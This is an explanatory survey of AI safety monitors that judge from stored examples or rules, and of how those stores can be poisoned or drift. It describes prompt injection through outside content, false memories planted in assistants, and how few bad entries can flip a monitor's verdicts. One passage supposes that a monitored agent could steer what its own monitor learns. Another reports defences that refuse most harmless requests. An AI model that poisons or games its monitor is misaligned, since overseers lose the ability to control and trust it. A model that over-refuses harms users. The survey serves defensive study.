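# Poisoning and drift in the stored examples that AI safety monitors rely on

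## How does a safety monitor judge from stored examples?

A safety monitor is a system that judges whether a request to an AI model, the model's output or an action by an AI agent is safe. An agent here is a language model that acts through tools such as an email account, a web browser or a code editor. Developers use monitors because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not stop every jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round that training).

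A common kind of monitor is a classifier that engineers make by fine-tuning a model (continuing its training) on examples of safe and unsafe text. Its criteria for telling them apart are stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so changing the criteria means training the model again. Another kind of monitor keeps part of its criteria outside the weights, in a store of past cases, examples or rules. For each new case, it looks up the most similar entries and shows them to a language model, which uses them to reach a verdict. An operator can change such a monitor in minutes by adding an entry, but so can anyone else who finds a way to add one. Verdicts can also shift as entries added in good faith accumulate.

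### One request through Class-RAG

*Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes an early monitor of this design, built at Meta. The name combines classification with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which means fetching relevant text and adding it to a language model's prompt before the model answers.

Suppose a user asks an image generator for a surgeon's steady hand guiding a scalpel through delicate tissue. An embedding model converts the sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts lie close together. A search module compares this embedding with those in the store by straight-line distance and retrieves the two nearest entries labeled "safe" and the two nearest labeled "unsafe". Each entry contains a text, its label and a short explanation of the label. The system puts these entries into one prompt, with the user's request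 underneath, and sends it to the classifier, a version of Meta's open model Llama-3-8b that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned for this task. The classifier produces a single word, and the probability it gives to "unsafe" is the score.

During training, the classifier learned to give its answer, then name the entries it relied on, then explain its reasoning. In deployment it stops after the answer, which saves time. An operator who wants to know why Class-RAG blocked a request therefore has four entries to look at but no written explanation.

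The surgeon request comes from a training example in the paper's appendix. One of the entries retrieved for it, labeled unsafe, has a surgeon's "steady hand" guiding a scalpel, with an explanation that surgery may trigger or glorify self-harm. Another, labeled safe, has a surgeon's "confident hand" on the scalpel, with an explanation that the scene is neutral and professional. A person would struggle to find any difference between the two entries apart from the label. The example teaches the classifier to answer "unsafe" because the request resembles the unsafe entry. In a borderline case like this one, the nearest entries determine the classifier's answer.

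The classifier gets two safe and two unsafe examples even when a request is easy to judge. Another request in the appendix, typed with stray spaces, asks for a clock tower against the sky. The nearest unsafe entries are about an old man telling tales of his youth and another hobbling with a cane. Both are irrelevant to the request, so the classifier has to disregard them.

Chen and colleagues filled the store from CoPro, a collection of prompts for image generators, grouped by concept. For each concept, they sorted the safe prompts into seven clusters of similar texts and kept the prompt at the centre of each cluster, then did the same with the unsafe prompts. The store ended up with 7,050 entries, 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe. A larger model, Llama-3-70b, was given the labels when it wrote the explanations, so it would have justified a wrong label too.

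### Why designers want a store

A new example in Class-RAG's store takes effect within minutes to hours, depending on how fast the search index updates, while retraining a classifier typically takes days to weeks. An operator can also keep a separate store for each product, which costs less than keeping a separate model for each.

A second advantage is that the monitor can improve on unfamiliar material without any change to its weights. Chen and colleagues measured this with AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of blocked requests that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful requests that the monitor blocks. Requiring a higher score before blocking usually raises precision and lowers recall, and the curve plots one against the other at every threshold. A perfect classifier has an area of 1, while random scores give an area close to the share of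 harmful items in the test set. AUPRC suits test sets with few harmful items because it measures performance on the harmful class.

The researchers tested Class-RAG on two outside datasets, I2P++ and Unsafe Diffusion, and added increasing numbers of entries from those datasets to the original store.

| Outside entries added | Average AUPRC, I2P++ | Average AUPRC, Unsafe Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 | 0.914 |
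| 212 | 0.501 | 0.959 |
| 425 | 0.554 | 0.963 |
| 850 | 0.577 | 0.964 |
| 1,691 | 0.677 | 0.974 |

Each figure is an average over the plain test prompts and eight disguised versions of them, with changes such as typing errors, stray spaces and swapped characters. On the plain I2P++ prompts, the figure rose from 0.229 to 0.791. The first 212 entries, equal to 3% of the original store, produced about 60% of the total gain on I2P++, so a few well-placed entries can evidently change many verdicts.

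The added entries came from a validation portion of the same datasets that supplied the test prompts, so the experiment shows that the classifier can adapt quickly to a kind of request the operator has already collected, but not that it can handle new kinds. Retrieval can also hurt performance. The classifier averaged 0.303 on I2P++ with no retrieved entries, better than the 0.235 it reached with four entries from the original store, which suggests that entries about other kinds of request are worse than none. The classifier also relies on the stored labels even when they are wrong. When the researchers reversed every label in the store, nearly all verdicts on safe prompts reversed too.

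AUPRC summarises performance across all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one, and its operator sees two kinds of error. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that succeed, and the false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the monitor blocks. For example, if a monitor receives 100 harmful requests and 900 harmless ones, and blocks 92 of the harmful and 27 of the harmless, its attack success rate is 8% and its false refusal rate is 3%.

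The share of harmful requests a monitor lets through means little without the share of harmless requests it refuses, and vice versa. In *MEMBRANE*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on harmful agent tasks that an attacker had reworded persuasively. TrustAgent, a defence that puts written safety rules into the agent's planning, let through only 5.7% of the harmful tasks but refused 85.2% of the harmless ones. Researchers also define a successful attack differently. Choi and colleagues count an attack on a guarded chat model as successful once the monitor admits the request, while others count only harm that the model or agent goes on to commit. In research on poisoned question answering, where there may be no monitor, the attack success rate is the share of target questions that receive the attacker's answer.

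### Cases with written reasoning

A labelled example with a sentence of explanation works for a short prompt, but it offers little help in judging an agent, whose risky behaviour may only show over a series of steps. *AgentAuditor* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2025) stores whole cases instead. A language model describes the scenario (online shopping, for instance), the type of risk and how the agent behaved in each recorded run. The system then clusters these records and keeps the most central one from each cluster, aiming for about a tenth of the dataset. The same model receives the true label of each kept case and writes out a chain of reasoning from the facts to that label.

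To judge a new run, AgentAuditor first finds the stored cases whose content is most similar overall, then re-ranks them by how well scenario, risk and behaviour match. It adds the few best matches to the prompt with their reasoning, so the model can see how each case was judged as well as the outcome. With Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the model, AgentAuditor reached 96.1% accuracy on R-Judge, a benchmark of agent records with safe and unsafe labels. The stored cases came from the dataset under evaluation, an advantage that a newly deployed monitor would not have.

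*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) used the same design, with more human work in the store. Workerville is a benchmark that places agents in simulated workplaces and varies the pressure from supervisors, colleagues and memory. Three judges examine each recorded run after it ends, one for unauthorised disclosure, one for destructive operations and one for work that departs from what the user asked for. Their separate stores hold 241, 238 and 477 entries respectively, and each judge retrieves the three most similar entries from its own store. People annotated and reviewed every entry, which includes the task, the relevant part of the run, the label, the evidence for the label and the human reason for the decision. A general definition of "destructive operation" leaves many cases unclear, and the stored decisions show the judge how people classified particular ones.

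### Rules distilled from harmful episodes

A stored case describes only one event. *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system, SED, that turns events into general rules called policies. Each policy has a name, a description, a scope, a list of signs to look for, a list of responses, and a note on the harm that prompted it. SED reads from its policy library before the agent acts and writes to it afterwards.

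Reading:

1. An encoder embeds the new query, and the retriever ranks the stored policies by the similarity of their full text to the query.
2. The retriever goes down the ranking and picks three policies, at most two from any one family of related rules. It adds the more general rule that stands above each pick.
3. SED appends the rules to the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request, and the agent carries out the task.

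Writing:

4. When the task has ended, a judge examines the complete record of the run. The judge is a separate call to the same base model as the agent. It labels the run harmful or not and, if harmful, adds a diagnosis.
5. SED saves the harmful run in a memory of episodes. It discards harmless runs and runs in which the agent refused.
6. A further model call, the synthesiser, distils the harmful run into at most three new policies.
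7. An organiser compares each new policy's name with the five nearest names in the library. If none is close, the policy becomes a new top-level rule. Otherwise a language model merges it with an existing rule, groups it with related rules under a broader one, makes it the parent of an existing rule, or adds it separately.

For the next query, SED retrieves rules from the updated library. In most of the experiments, these rules instructed the defended agent itself and no separate system issued a verdict, so SED was not strictly a monitor. The exception was the DTap platform, where an additional guard could block an unsafe tool call before it ran. This difference matters when interpreting the results, because an agent can receive the right rule and still do the harmful thing. Le and colleagues list this among the ways SED fails.

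Distillation seems to improve the defence. Against X-Teaming, an automated attacker that revises its prompts in response to the defence, the undefended agent failed on 50% of harmful behaviours. Recalling raw records of earlier successful attacks reduced this to 19.7%, turning the records into policies reduced it to 14.0%, and organising the policies into families reduced it to 7.8%. The libraries are small. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, 17 harmful episodes became 12 policies. SED retrieved one of these, a rule against requests that invent an unrestricted "Developer Mode", 303 times. A small library is easy for a person to review, but a fault in one much-used rule would affect hundreds of cases.

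### Paired conditions for blocking and permitting

Choi and colleagues argue that monitors whose stores hold only attacks tend to refuse harmless requests that look like those attacks. Each entry in their monitor, Membrane, therefore lists both the conditions that justify blocking a request and similar-looking requests that the monitor must allow. The entry also records the action requested, the harm intended and the attack's strategy, such as persuasion or an assumed persona. Entries for agents also include the kind of tool action involved.

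The write loop starts from a pair of requests, one harmful and one harmless. In one of the paper's examples, the harmful request is for places where traffickers in South Africa sell ivory undetected, framed as academic research against poaching. The harmless one is for places to photograph elephants legally. Membrane's guard, the model that gives the verdicts, accepted the harmful request as research, so the interaction was labelled "jailbroken". (The other labels are "over-refusal", when the guard blocks the harmless request, and "correct".) A planner model then uses the label and the entries already retrieved to choose whether to create, update or delete an entry, or skip. Here it found no entry that covered the pattern and chose to create one, which a writer model composed. Finally, ordinary code with no language model checks the format, rejects near-duplicates and enforces a limit of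 200 entries. An entry that passes can be retrieved immediately, with no trial period.

The blocking side of the finished ivory entry covers persuasive requests for operational detail about illegal activities in general, but the permitting side only repeats the elephant-photography request almost word for word. A request from a real wildlife crime researcher would therefore match the blocking side much more closely than the permitting side.

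In the read loop, Membrane embeds the incoming request and collects 15 candidate entries by similarity. A critic, again a language model, marks each candidate as applying, possibly applying or not applying, and the system normally drops those that don't apply. If the critic rejects every candidate, the system keeps the two most similar. The guard then receives the request with the remaining entries and answers "safe" or "unsafe". The system passes safe requests to the protected model and refuses unsafe ones.

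Choi and colleagues added the system's components one at a time and used the same guard throughout, so their results let us directly compare kinds of entry. The figures below are percentages, averaged over plain requests and six types of jailbreak. AgentHarm is a set of harmful tasks for agents.

| What the store holds | HarmBench: attack success | HarmBench: false refusal | AgentHarm: attack success | AgentHarm: false refusal |
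|---|---|---|---|---|
| No store | 52.8 | 4.3 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Past requests with the guard's verdicts | 42.4 | 1.9 | 30.3 | 12.7 |
| One-sided descriptions of attacks | 15.5 | 13.7 | 18.7 | 27.3 |
| Paired conditions | 13.2 | 3.7 | 22.3 | 13.2 |

One-sided descriptions stop far more attacks than raw past requests do, but they also cause many more false refusals. Pairing removes most of the added false refusals, although it lets slightly more attacks through on AgentHarm. The comparison is slightly unfair to raw examples because the method in the second row stores the guard's own decisions, including its mistakes, while Class-RAG stores the dataset's labels. The false refusal rate on HarmBench is also low partly because the harmless requests are fairly ordinary. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, Membrane still refused 33.5%, down from 56.9% without its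 store.

### Who writes the entries

A write path is any route by which an entry enters the store or changes once it is there. In a curated store, people control that path. Engineers chose the source and the selection method for Class-RAG's store, and reviewers approved every entry in Workerville's. AgentAuditor's store is partly curated, with labels from people and reasoning from a model. SED and Membrane are self-evolving monitors, which write new entries from their own experience without retraining their models. Their later verdicts therefore draw on requests from users, including attackers.

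Membrane is not yet fully self-evolving. Choi and colleagues froze the store after a warm-up period in most of their tests. When they let it grow during live traffic, a reviewer model from another family judged each interaction, but the harmless counterparts still came from a list prepared in advance. Membrane cannot yet produce a suitable counterpart on the spot, and without one it cannot write the part of an entry that covers what to allow.

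Curation does not guarantee clean entries either. One of the unsafe entries retrieved for the clock tower describes an old man telling tales of his youth. Its label is hard to defend, and its explanation reads "fail to query metagen", apparently a software error message. Tracing such an entry requires provenance, a record of where it came from and who approved it. Membrane attaches a short provenance record to each entry, and its search can give less weight to entries from unvetted sources. Choi and colleagues examined this weighting when they tested the store against deliberate corruption.

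Poisoning means deliberately causing the store to hold entries that distort later verdicts. Suppose that 10 of the 100 harmful requests in the invented example concern invoice fraud, and that the monitor used to block all 10. An attacker adds a few entries that label such requests safe, and all 10 now pass. The overall attack success rate rises from 8% to 18% and the false refusal rate stays at 3%, but the monitor no longer blocks any of the invoice fraud requests. An attacker can also add entries that label harmless requests unsafe, until the monitor blocks so much ordinary work that its users want it switched off.

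Drift is a gradual change in a monitor's verdicts on the same kind of case as its stored examples change, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose reviewers respond to a wave of invoice fraud by adding 200 entries, all accurate, over several months. Attack success falls from 8% to 5% (5 of 100 harmful requests), but false refusal rises from 3% to 7% (63 of 900 harmless requests), and many of the blocked harmless requests are plain bookkeeping questions. An operator who tracks only attacks would record an improvement.

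## Who can put a bad entry into the store?

A bad entry can reach a monitor's store by at least seven write paths. A few people can write an entry directly, but everyone else can only influence an event, such as a request or an agent's run, that the system later turns into an entry.

| Who or what holds the path | Access needed | What the holder can change | Trace it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curators and labellers | The normal permissions of their job | Which examples enter, with what labels and explanations | Dataset versions and review records, though a deliberate wrong label looks like a mistake |
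| Insiders with direct write access | Credentials for the store | Any part of any entry, perhaps including its provenance | Database logs, and an entry with no request or run behind it |
| Users whose interactions the system logs | An ordinary account | The cases that become entries, but not the entries' wording | Logged requests tied to an account |
| Authors of outside content | A web page, email or document that the agent will read | What the agent reads, and so what it may do | The text in the record of the run, often with no known author |
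| The monitored agent | Its normal tools | The actions and messages that the judge examines | The record of the run, partly in the agent's own words |
| The judge that labels cases | Its place in the write loop | The label, the diagnosis and whether the system stores anything | A verdict that nobody can check once the run's record is gone |
| Routines that merge or delete entries | Automatic write access | The scope, wording and survival of existing entries | Earlier versions, if the operator keeps them |

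The last column depends on the operator keeping good records. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) found no robust mechanism in current agent systems for tracking where stored entries came from.

### People with permission to write

A curator can damage a store unintentionally by labelling examples carelessly. The prompt in Chen and colleagues' Class-RAG has no field for who chose each label, so the classifier cannot give less weight to a careless curator's labels.

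Someone with credentials for the store can skip whatever checks apply to normal entries. Choi and colleagues considered two attackers on their monitor, Membrane. One knows the exact format of an entry and writes finished entries straight into the store. The other controls the feedback Membrane learns from but cannot see inside the system, so this attacker can add bad entries only through the normal learning process. They judged that direct writing would be more damaging if an attacker gained that access.

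### From a request or a web page to a rule

Users of a self-evolving monitor supply much of the material from which its entries are made. They cannot write the entries, but they can choose which cases the monitor receives. Their influence still depends on how those cases are labelled. In Membrane's live tests, a separate reviewer model judged each interaction without seeing the benchmark's labels.

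People who write outside content can also put a bad entry into the store, though less directly, because they have no access to the store itself. They usually use prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that an agent reads so that the agent obeys them instead of its user. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) demonstrates this with SED, the system that distils harmful runs into general rules. The experiment used a simulated Slack workplace from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. A hidden instruction told the agent to add an outsider to a private channel, and the agent did so. SED's judge correctly labelled the run harmful, and SED then wrote a rule from it. The rule could be much broader than the attack, so that the agent later refused legitimate requests to add people to channels.

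This path works only if the agent follows the injected instruction. When Noor and Jiang tested several models as the agent, Nemotron and gpt-oss-120b each followed the Slack instruction in seven of eight trials. GLM-5.3 and Kimi-K3 never followed it, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash resisted all 16 attempts in a similar banking test. When the agent resists, there is no harmful run for SED to learn from, so making the agent more robust also protects the monitor's store.

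The judge matters more in a real deployment than in SED's original tests. The released code for AgentDojo uses the benchmark's answer key to decide which runs to store. No operator has such a key, so Noor and Jiang used SED's judge. They tried ten times to make it mislabel a run by planting false evidence of harm in the data that the agent read, and failed each time. It also detected all three harmful acts that they had split into innocent-looking steps. But even with no attacker present, it labelled some harmless runs harmful, including runs in which the agent added an internal colleague or summarised a restricted channel for someone with permission to read it. SED can turn such a run into a rule, as it does with a real attack. Noor and Jiang did not measure how often this happens.

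Other people can influence the store through the monitored agent, which also produces the record that the judge examines. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*, point out that a self-evolving agent generates its own learning material, which outsiders can influence through the agent's surroundings. In principle, an agent could also behave in ways that lead its monitor to learn something that benefits the agent. SED limits this by writing rules only from harmful runs, so it would be easier for an agent to make SED too strict than to get it to treat something dangerous as safe.

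Merging and deleting entries can change a store even when no new case is at fault. Because SED retrieves a broader rule along with any rule beneath it, one bad generalisation by its organiser could affect many related cases. Noor and Jiang tried to cause this by introducing related rules, but the organiser kept the useful rule or strengthened it. They also tried to crowd a useful rule out of retrieval by adding entries, but failed because SED ranks entries by relevance, not age.

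### What experiments on task agents add

Most of the evidence on indirect writes comes from task agents, such as personal assistants and coding agents. These agents store facts, preferences and procedures for later work, rather than safety verdicts. The findings apply to monitors only where the write paths are similar.

Dash and colleagues give the most systematic account of those paths. They assume an attacker who can only place content where the agent will come across it, and who cannot read or edit the memory, act as the user or see which model is running. The researchers identify four channels through which an agent writes to its long-term memory. The table gives the share of attacks that got the planted instruction into the memory of two open-source agents, OpenClaw and HERMES. Where there are two figures, the researchers tested two kinds of attack. The last column gives the nearest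 equivalent in a monitor such as SED or Membrane.

| Channel | What starts the write | Stored by OpenClaw | Stored by HERMES | Nearest equivalent in a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text that tells the agent to remember something | 18.3%, 67.9% | 42.7%, 76.0% | None by design |
| Standing policy | A general instruction to keep relevant information | 8.3%, 31.7% | 64.5%, 73.3% | The decision that a case deserves an entry |
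| Compaction | A full context or the end of a session, after which the agent summarises what happened | 45.1% | 85.2% | Summarising runs and merging entries |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task that the agent turns into a reusable skill | No such channel | 58.3% | Distilling a harmful run into a rule |

The channels are open to attack because of nine weaknesses. Two are in the language model, which cannot reliably tell instructions from data and loses track of which source a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which describe vaguely what to store and do not separate trusted from untrusted sources when the agent summarises. The remaining five are in the surrounding system:

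- Nothing checks an entry between the decision to write it and its storage.
- Material from every source shares one context.
- Outsiders can influence when compaction happens.
- Nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it.
- An agent that refines its own skills can entrench a bad one.

A monitor has some protection here because a judge assesses the event before an entry reaches the store. But it shares several of the other weaknesses. For example, Membrane's final check on a new entry does not test whether the lesson is right.

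The storage rates come from MPBench, Dash and colleagues' benchmark of 3,240 attack cases across seven kinds of work, including email, web browsing and file operations. In each case, the agent first does a task that involves the planted text, and a language model checks whether the agent stored the instruction in memory. Then a new session on a related subject tests whether the stored instruction changes what the agent does. On average, HERMES stored the instruction in 66.7% of cases and acted on 64.7% of those it had stored. The figures for OpenClaw were 34.3% and 17.4%. For the five kinds of attack that both agents faced, multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of about 44% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw.

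Dash and colleagues conclude that agents which write and retrieve more freely are easier to poison. HERMES has a looser policy on what to keep, summarises after only 2,200 characters and loads its memory into every new session. OpenClaw checks its memory only when it decides to search. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in all these respects, so the experiment cannot show how much each difference matters. Both agents also ran on the same model, GPT-OSS-120B. A monitor resembles HERMES in that it normally consults its store for every case.

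Whether an agent stores planted text also depends on the model and on whether the assistant or a separate component writes the memories. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 700 pairs of a document and a false memory that an attacker might want an assistant to form about its user. The attacker controlled only the document. In 500 pairs the false memory concerned the assistant's conversation, and in 200 it concerned actions such as using tools. When the assistant managed its own memory, the six models stored between 64.2% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 99.8% (GPT-5.5) of the false memories about conversation, and between 6.5% (Sonnet 4.6) and 97.0% (GPT-5.4) of those about actions. A separate memory manager, which watched the conversation and decided what to keep, is closer to a monitor. It stored less for every model in both groups, but still up to 86.4%.

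A false memory had little effect unless the later conversation was on a similar subject. A model that selected relevant memories retrieved the false one for at least 90% of related requests and at most 18% of unrelated ones. Measured from the document to the changed behaviour, attacks on conversation succeeded in 41.0% to 73.9% of related cases, and attacks on actions in 3.0% to 66.0%. Monitors also retrieve by similarity, so a bad entry should mostly distort verdicts on similar cases, and a test on general traffic could easily miss it.

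Pulipaka and colleagues also tried some attacks on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each stored the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi in 22 of 25. The researchers had picked attacks that already worked in the laboratory, so the results show that the problem exists in real products but not how common it is.

*MemoryDojo*, a benchmark by Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), follows a planted instruction over a longer period. It has 155 sequences of tasks, in which the agent starts each task afresh but keeps its memory. In the main tests, the attacker adds text to one tool result in the first task and does nothing more. With GPT-5.6-Luna and tasks from a single domain, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 15% to 46% of sequences, depending on which of five memory systems it used. After the researchers tuned the text to each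 memory system, the range was 30% to 71%.

The planted content also spread. An agent that retrieves a bad entry may act on it, and the memory system may then store a record of that action. Before tuning, in 18% to 40% of the tasks where the agent retrieved planted content, some of it came from entries the system had written or rewritten after the original exposure. With tuned text, this rose to 37% to 63%. Deleting the first bad entry may therefore leave planted content in later entries. The same could happen in SED, where the agent follows stored rules and its later runs supply new ones.

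A store that holds a lot of material is harder to poison. Yang and colleagues put about 48 ordinary conversations into memory before some of the sequences began. The attacker's aim then appeared in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none for one system, Letta. But with another system, Memora, 45% of sequences still contained at least one affected task. An operator who measures only the average effect per case could miss this.

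*MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, 2025) shows that a few bad records can account for much of what an agent retrieves. The store held 110 records of supposedly successful data-analysis tasks, 10 of which recommended unsafe shortcuts. The agent retrieved 48 records in response to 12 ordinary requests, and 23 of them were bad. Bad records therefore made up 9% of the store but 48% of the records retrieved. However, the attacker's document made the agent build this store, so the attacker had supplied the 100 good records as well. Srivastava and He also did not measure how often the agent took a shortcut after retrieving it. The result is better evidence about how bad records compete with good ones for retrieval than about what an outsider could do to a store that someone else had filled.

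These percentages cannot be used to rank the attacks because the tests start at different points. *MemoryGraft* starts with a store that already contains bad entries, whereas MPBench starts with text that the agent has not yet stored. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), makes the same point about research in this area generally, saying that rates for writing an entry, retrieving it and triggering a delayed effect need different denominators.

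### Do the studies assume too much access?

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, object that much of the research gives attackers access they would rarely have. They cite AgentPoison, in which the attacker puts bad examples directly into memory, and MINJA, in which the attacker plants them by talking to the agent. They argue that talking to a personal assistant would require the owner's credentials. Another attack, Zombie Agents, uses web pages but needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent. They also complain that Srivastava and He tested their own implementation in *MemoryGraft*. This seems unfair, since the agent came from the existing MetaGPT framework. A better complaint is that the agent runs code it finds in documentation, and that the attacker knows which files it will read. Srivastava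 and He describe the setting as close to "white-box or semi-white-box".

Later work has largely answered the objection for attackers who only write outside content. Torres and colleagues built an attack that needs only emails and calendar invitations, and tried it in 16 scenarios on five memory designs with four language models. The agents stored the planted content about 98% of the time, and it changed their behaviour about 60% of the time on average. Dash, Pulipaka and Yang and their colleagues also kept their attackers outside the system. For a monitor, the doubtful assumption is that planted content will be stored, because many of these assistants store almost everything they read, while SED stores a lesson only after an agent has done something harmful.

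Torres and colleagues found the lowest rates, 28% to 63%, in ExpeL, a design that stores past runs as examples. They think the models treated an example as less authoritative than a fact. This gives little reassurance about the many monitors that also store examples. The result comes from one design, which also followed 92% of ordinary prompt injections, and a classifier like Class-RAG's is trained to follow its examples.

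The objection applies least well to monitors when the attacker is a user. A personal assistant has one owner, but anyone with an account can send requests to a public chatbot, and its monitor may learn from all of those requests in one shared store. Dash and colleagues excluded shared stores from their study, so their figures do not cover this case. But a user who can send requests does not control the labels. Even the weaker of Choi and colleagues' two attackers has considerably more power than an ordinary customer, because it controls the whole feedback loop and the researchers suppressed the normal guard mechanism while planting the bad entries.

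The objection does apply to experiments on insiders with direct write access if researchers present the results as a threat from the general public. Such experiments show how much damage a dishonest employee or someone with stolen credentials could do, but they give little evidence of how likely that is. The objection doesn't apply to curators and labellers, because they need access to do their jobs and their honest mistakes can have the same effect as sabotage.

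The monitored agent also has its access by design. None of these experiments tested whether an agent would use that access to weaken its monitor, so this remains uncertain. An outsider who wants to use the judge or the merging routine has to mislead it, and Noor and Jiang's failed attempts suggest that this is harder than poisoning an assistant's memory. But they made only a handful of attempts, with one model behind all of SED's learning components. The judge's false alarms are the least speculative of the risks on these automated paths because they occurred without an attacker.

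## How few bad entries can change a verdict?

A single bad entry can sometimes change a verdict, even in a store of millions. First, the monitor must retrieve the entry when it judges a case, which usually means that the entry's embedding is closer to the case than those of most competing entries. Second, the entry must sway the language model, which reads it together with the case and the other retrieved entries.

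### Five texts among 2.7 million

The two conditions come from research on question answering, in which a system looks up texts and a language model answers from them. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) derived the conditions for an attacker who can add texts to the store but cannot read it or query the model. They chose a wrong answer for each of 100 factual questions from Natural Questions, a standard test set, and added five bad texts per question to a store of 2,681,468 Wikipedia texts. The system retrieved five texts for each question. With PaLM 2 and GPT-4, two leading models of the time, it gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

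The five texts made up about two millionths of the store, but on average 96% of what the system retrieved for the question they targeted. A bigger store hardly helped, because clean texts on other subjects never reach the model, however many there are. With 21 million Wikipedia passages, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time. The bad records in *MemoryGraft* likewise made up a much larger share of what the agent retrieved than of its store.

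Retrieval by similarity also limits the effect on other questions. When Zou and colleagues asked 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the system retrieved a bad text for at most 0.9% of them and changed its answer to at most 0.4%.

A bad entry in a store affects only the cases for which the monitor retrieves it, but poisoned training data changes the model's weights, so its effect doesn't depend on retrieval. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), corrupting 1% of the examples used to fine-tune Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, made it flag almost every harmless item in the format that the attacker had targeted. Other formats were barely affected.

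Zou and colleagues also showed that neither condition is sufficient on its own. An older attack filled 99% of the retrieved set with unpersuasive texts and produced the attacker's answer 1% of the time. Another attack produced texts that the system never retrieved, and it succeeded 2% of the time. A third filled about half of the retrieved set with persuasive texts and succeeded 69% of the time. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, the third attack filled 99% of the retrieved set and succeeded every time.

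### A vote among neighbours

The effect of a few entries is easiest to calculate for a monitor that has no language model and takes a vote among the stored entries nearest to the case. Suppose it looks at the 11 nearest entries, 9 labelled unsafe and 2 labelled safe, and blocks the request if most are unsafe. An attacker adds entries labelled safe, and each one displaces an unsafe entry from the 11.

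| Safe entries added | Unsafe neighbours | Safe neighbours | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 2 | Block |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | Block |
| 4 | 5 | 6 | Allow |

Three added entries leave the majority intact, but four overturn it. In general, if *k* is the number of neighbours (an odd number) and *u* of them are unsafe, the attacker needs *u* − (*k* − 1)/2 entries, which here is 9 − 5 = 4. The size of the store doesn't affect this number, because only the genuine entries close to the case make the attack harder. Four entries would be about 4% of a store of 100 and 0.0004% of a store of a million, and would overturn the majority in both.

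The attacker needs at least four entries in this example. Each new entry pushes out the furthest neighbour, so if the two safe neighbours are the furthest, the first two additions change nothing and the attacker needs six. Borderline cases need far fewer. If the vote starts at six to five for blocking, one entry can reverse it.

The number of bad entries needed also depends on the voting rule. Some monitors could require a unanimous vote before blocking, as case-based spam filters have done to protect legitimate mail. One safe neighbour would then prevent a block, so the request in the example would pass even without an attacker. But someone who wanted the monitor to block a harmless request would have to make all 11 neighbours unsafe. Robustness certificates use similar counts to guarantee that a verdict will not change under a stated number of bad entries.

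### Why one text can outweigh four

The arithmetic is only a rough guide to a monitor that uses a language model, because language models do not take a vote. Zou and colleagues measured the difference by varying how many of the five retrieved texts were bad. The table gives the percentage of questions that received the attacker's answer, and the last row shows what a simple majority vote would have produced. MS-MARCO is a set of questions from a search engine.

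| Bad texts among the five | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48 | 76 | 84 | 90 | 100 |
| HotpotQA | 54 | 64 | 78 | 88 | 100 |
| MS-MARCO | 44 | 65 | 84 | 93 | 99 |
| Majority vote | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

One bad text among four clean ones prevailed about half the time, although it would have lost every vote. One likely reason is that many of the clean texts do not answer the question. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) checked 50 questions from Natural Questions and found that most had fewer than three relevant texts among the five retrieved. So when a bad text plainly states its answer, only one or two of the other texts may state the right answer.

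Zhang and colleagues then limited the attacker to one text per question. Texts like those in *PoisonedRAG* still succeeded on 52% to 69% of questions from Natural Questions, depending on the model. More persuasive texts succeeded on 85% to 97%, and did about as well when the system retrieved 30 texts instead of five. *DenialRAG* (2026) similarly reports that clean passages did little to weaken another single-text attack. The bad passage's position in the context also made little difference. Those tests always included the bad passage in the context, so they measured how persuasive it was but not how hard it would be to get it retrieved.

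The share of bad texts in the retrieved set matters much more than their share of the store, but it does not determine the outcome by itself. It matters most when the bad texts are only moderately persuasive. When Zou and colleagues had the system retrieve 50 texts, of which about five were bad, the attack's success rate on HotpotQA fell from well over 90% to between 41% and 43%. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (2026) points out that retrieving more texts brings in more clean evidence but also gives bad texts more chances to appear.

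Clean texts help most when they are about the same subject. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared attacks on standard datasets and on versions expanded with more texts that were relevant and correct. The attacks consistently succeeded less often on the expanded versions. Zhang and colleagues found that adding correct texts cut the success rate of the *PoisonedRAG* attack, with one poisoned text per question, from 69% to 14%, but their own attack still succeeded about 80% of the time.

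A well-labelled entry close to the case is a monitor's equivalent of a correct text on the same subject. A monitor should therefore be easiest to mislead about new kinds of request, because its store has few genuine entries for them. Such requests are also the main reason for adding entries quickly.

### Reversing every label

Most of the experiments above concern answers to factual questions. Chen and colleagues provide the most direct measure of how far stored labels control a safety monitor's verdict. They reversed every label in Class-RAG's store, removed the explanations, and ran the classifier on test prompts from the same dataset as the store.

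| True label | Test prompts | Verdicts that reversed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 8,184 | 8,142 | 99.49% |
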